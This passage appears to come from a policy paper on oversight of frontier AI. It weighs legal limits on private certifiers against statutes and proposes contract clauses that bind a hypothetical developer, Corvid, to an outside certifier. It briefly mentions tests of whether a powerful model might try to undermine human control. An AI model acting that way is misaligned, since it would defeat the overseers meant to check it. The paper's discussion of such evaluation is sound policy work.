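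Recent cases make a similar distinction. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company help run a federal telephone subsidy because a government agency kept the final say. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington blocked FINRA, the private regulator of US stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before a government agency could review the decision. That ruling was a temporary injunction, so the firm had shown only that it would probably win.

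The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because a licensed IVO's adverse opinion cannot stop a release. A law that banned any model without METR's signature would be legally vulnerable unless officials could review and overrule METR. Those officials would have to understand the assessment well enough to disagree with it, so the government would still have to pay for its own expertise. A purely contractual scheme avoids the doctrine altogether because Corvid would have agreed to be bound.

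### Speed against staying power

Private schemes are quicker. METR was working inside Anthropic less than five weeks after Amodei's pledge, while the FRONTIER Act had not reached a vote four months after its introduction. Private reviewers can also persuade companies to make changes. After criticizing the February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

There is also a case for not writing detailed rules yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. A statute that required today's tests might force certifiers to keep using them after everyone knew they were poor.

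But this argument supports flexible tests, and the promises that companies changed or broke in 2026 were mostly not about test methods. Anthropic changed what it would do if its safeguards fell short, and OpenAI offered its evaluators less access than Altman had promised. Neither change was needed to keep up with the science of testing. Cotra's point is also a reason to limit redaction, because a young science improves when outsiders can examine the evidence.

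A private scheme can let the certifier change its tests every month while making its own powers very difficult to change. That leaves the problem of getting a developer to sign. Goodwill may be enough for a pilot, but ICANN and OpenAI made firmer commitments when a government could withhold something they wanted. A buyer of frontier AI has similar leverage before it signs a purchase contract, and so does an investor before a share sale. The state hospitals could refuse to buy Rook until Corvid accepted these clauses:

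| Clause | The failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Corvid needs an outside shareholder's consent to weaken the certifier's powers or its own duty to suspend a model, and no change applies to a model already under review. | Anthropic's board could drop the promise to pause. |
| The contract names who decides whether a threshold has been crossed, and sets a deadline. | METR and Anthropic could disagree about the early warning threshold without anyone to settle it. |
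| The certifier may interview any employee and choose its own staff, subject only to security checks. | OpenAI limits which employees Apollo can talk to and approves the staff Transluce sends. |
| An arbitrator reads disputed redactions and rules within 30 days. | Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on its own authority. |
| Anyone with new evidence of danger may ask for a review and must receive written reasons. | The Accord gives no outsider a way to complain. |
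| The arbitrator can suspend a certificate or a particular use of the model, without sending the question back to Corvid. | ICANN's panels returned the .africa and .web disputes to the board that had mishandled them. |
| A trustee pays the certifier for a fixed term, and the certifier does no other significant business with Corvid. | Anthropic pays Accenture directly and runs a joint business with it. |
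| Corvid forfeits money held by a trustee if it defies a ruling. | Meta followed cheap rulings but declined to suspend Hun Sen. |
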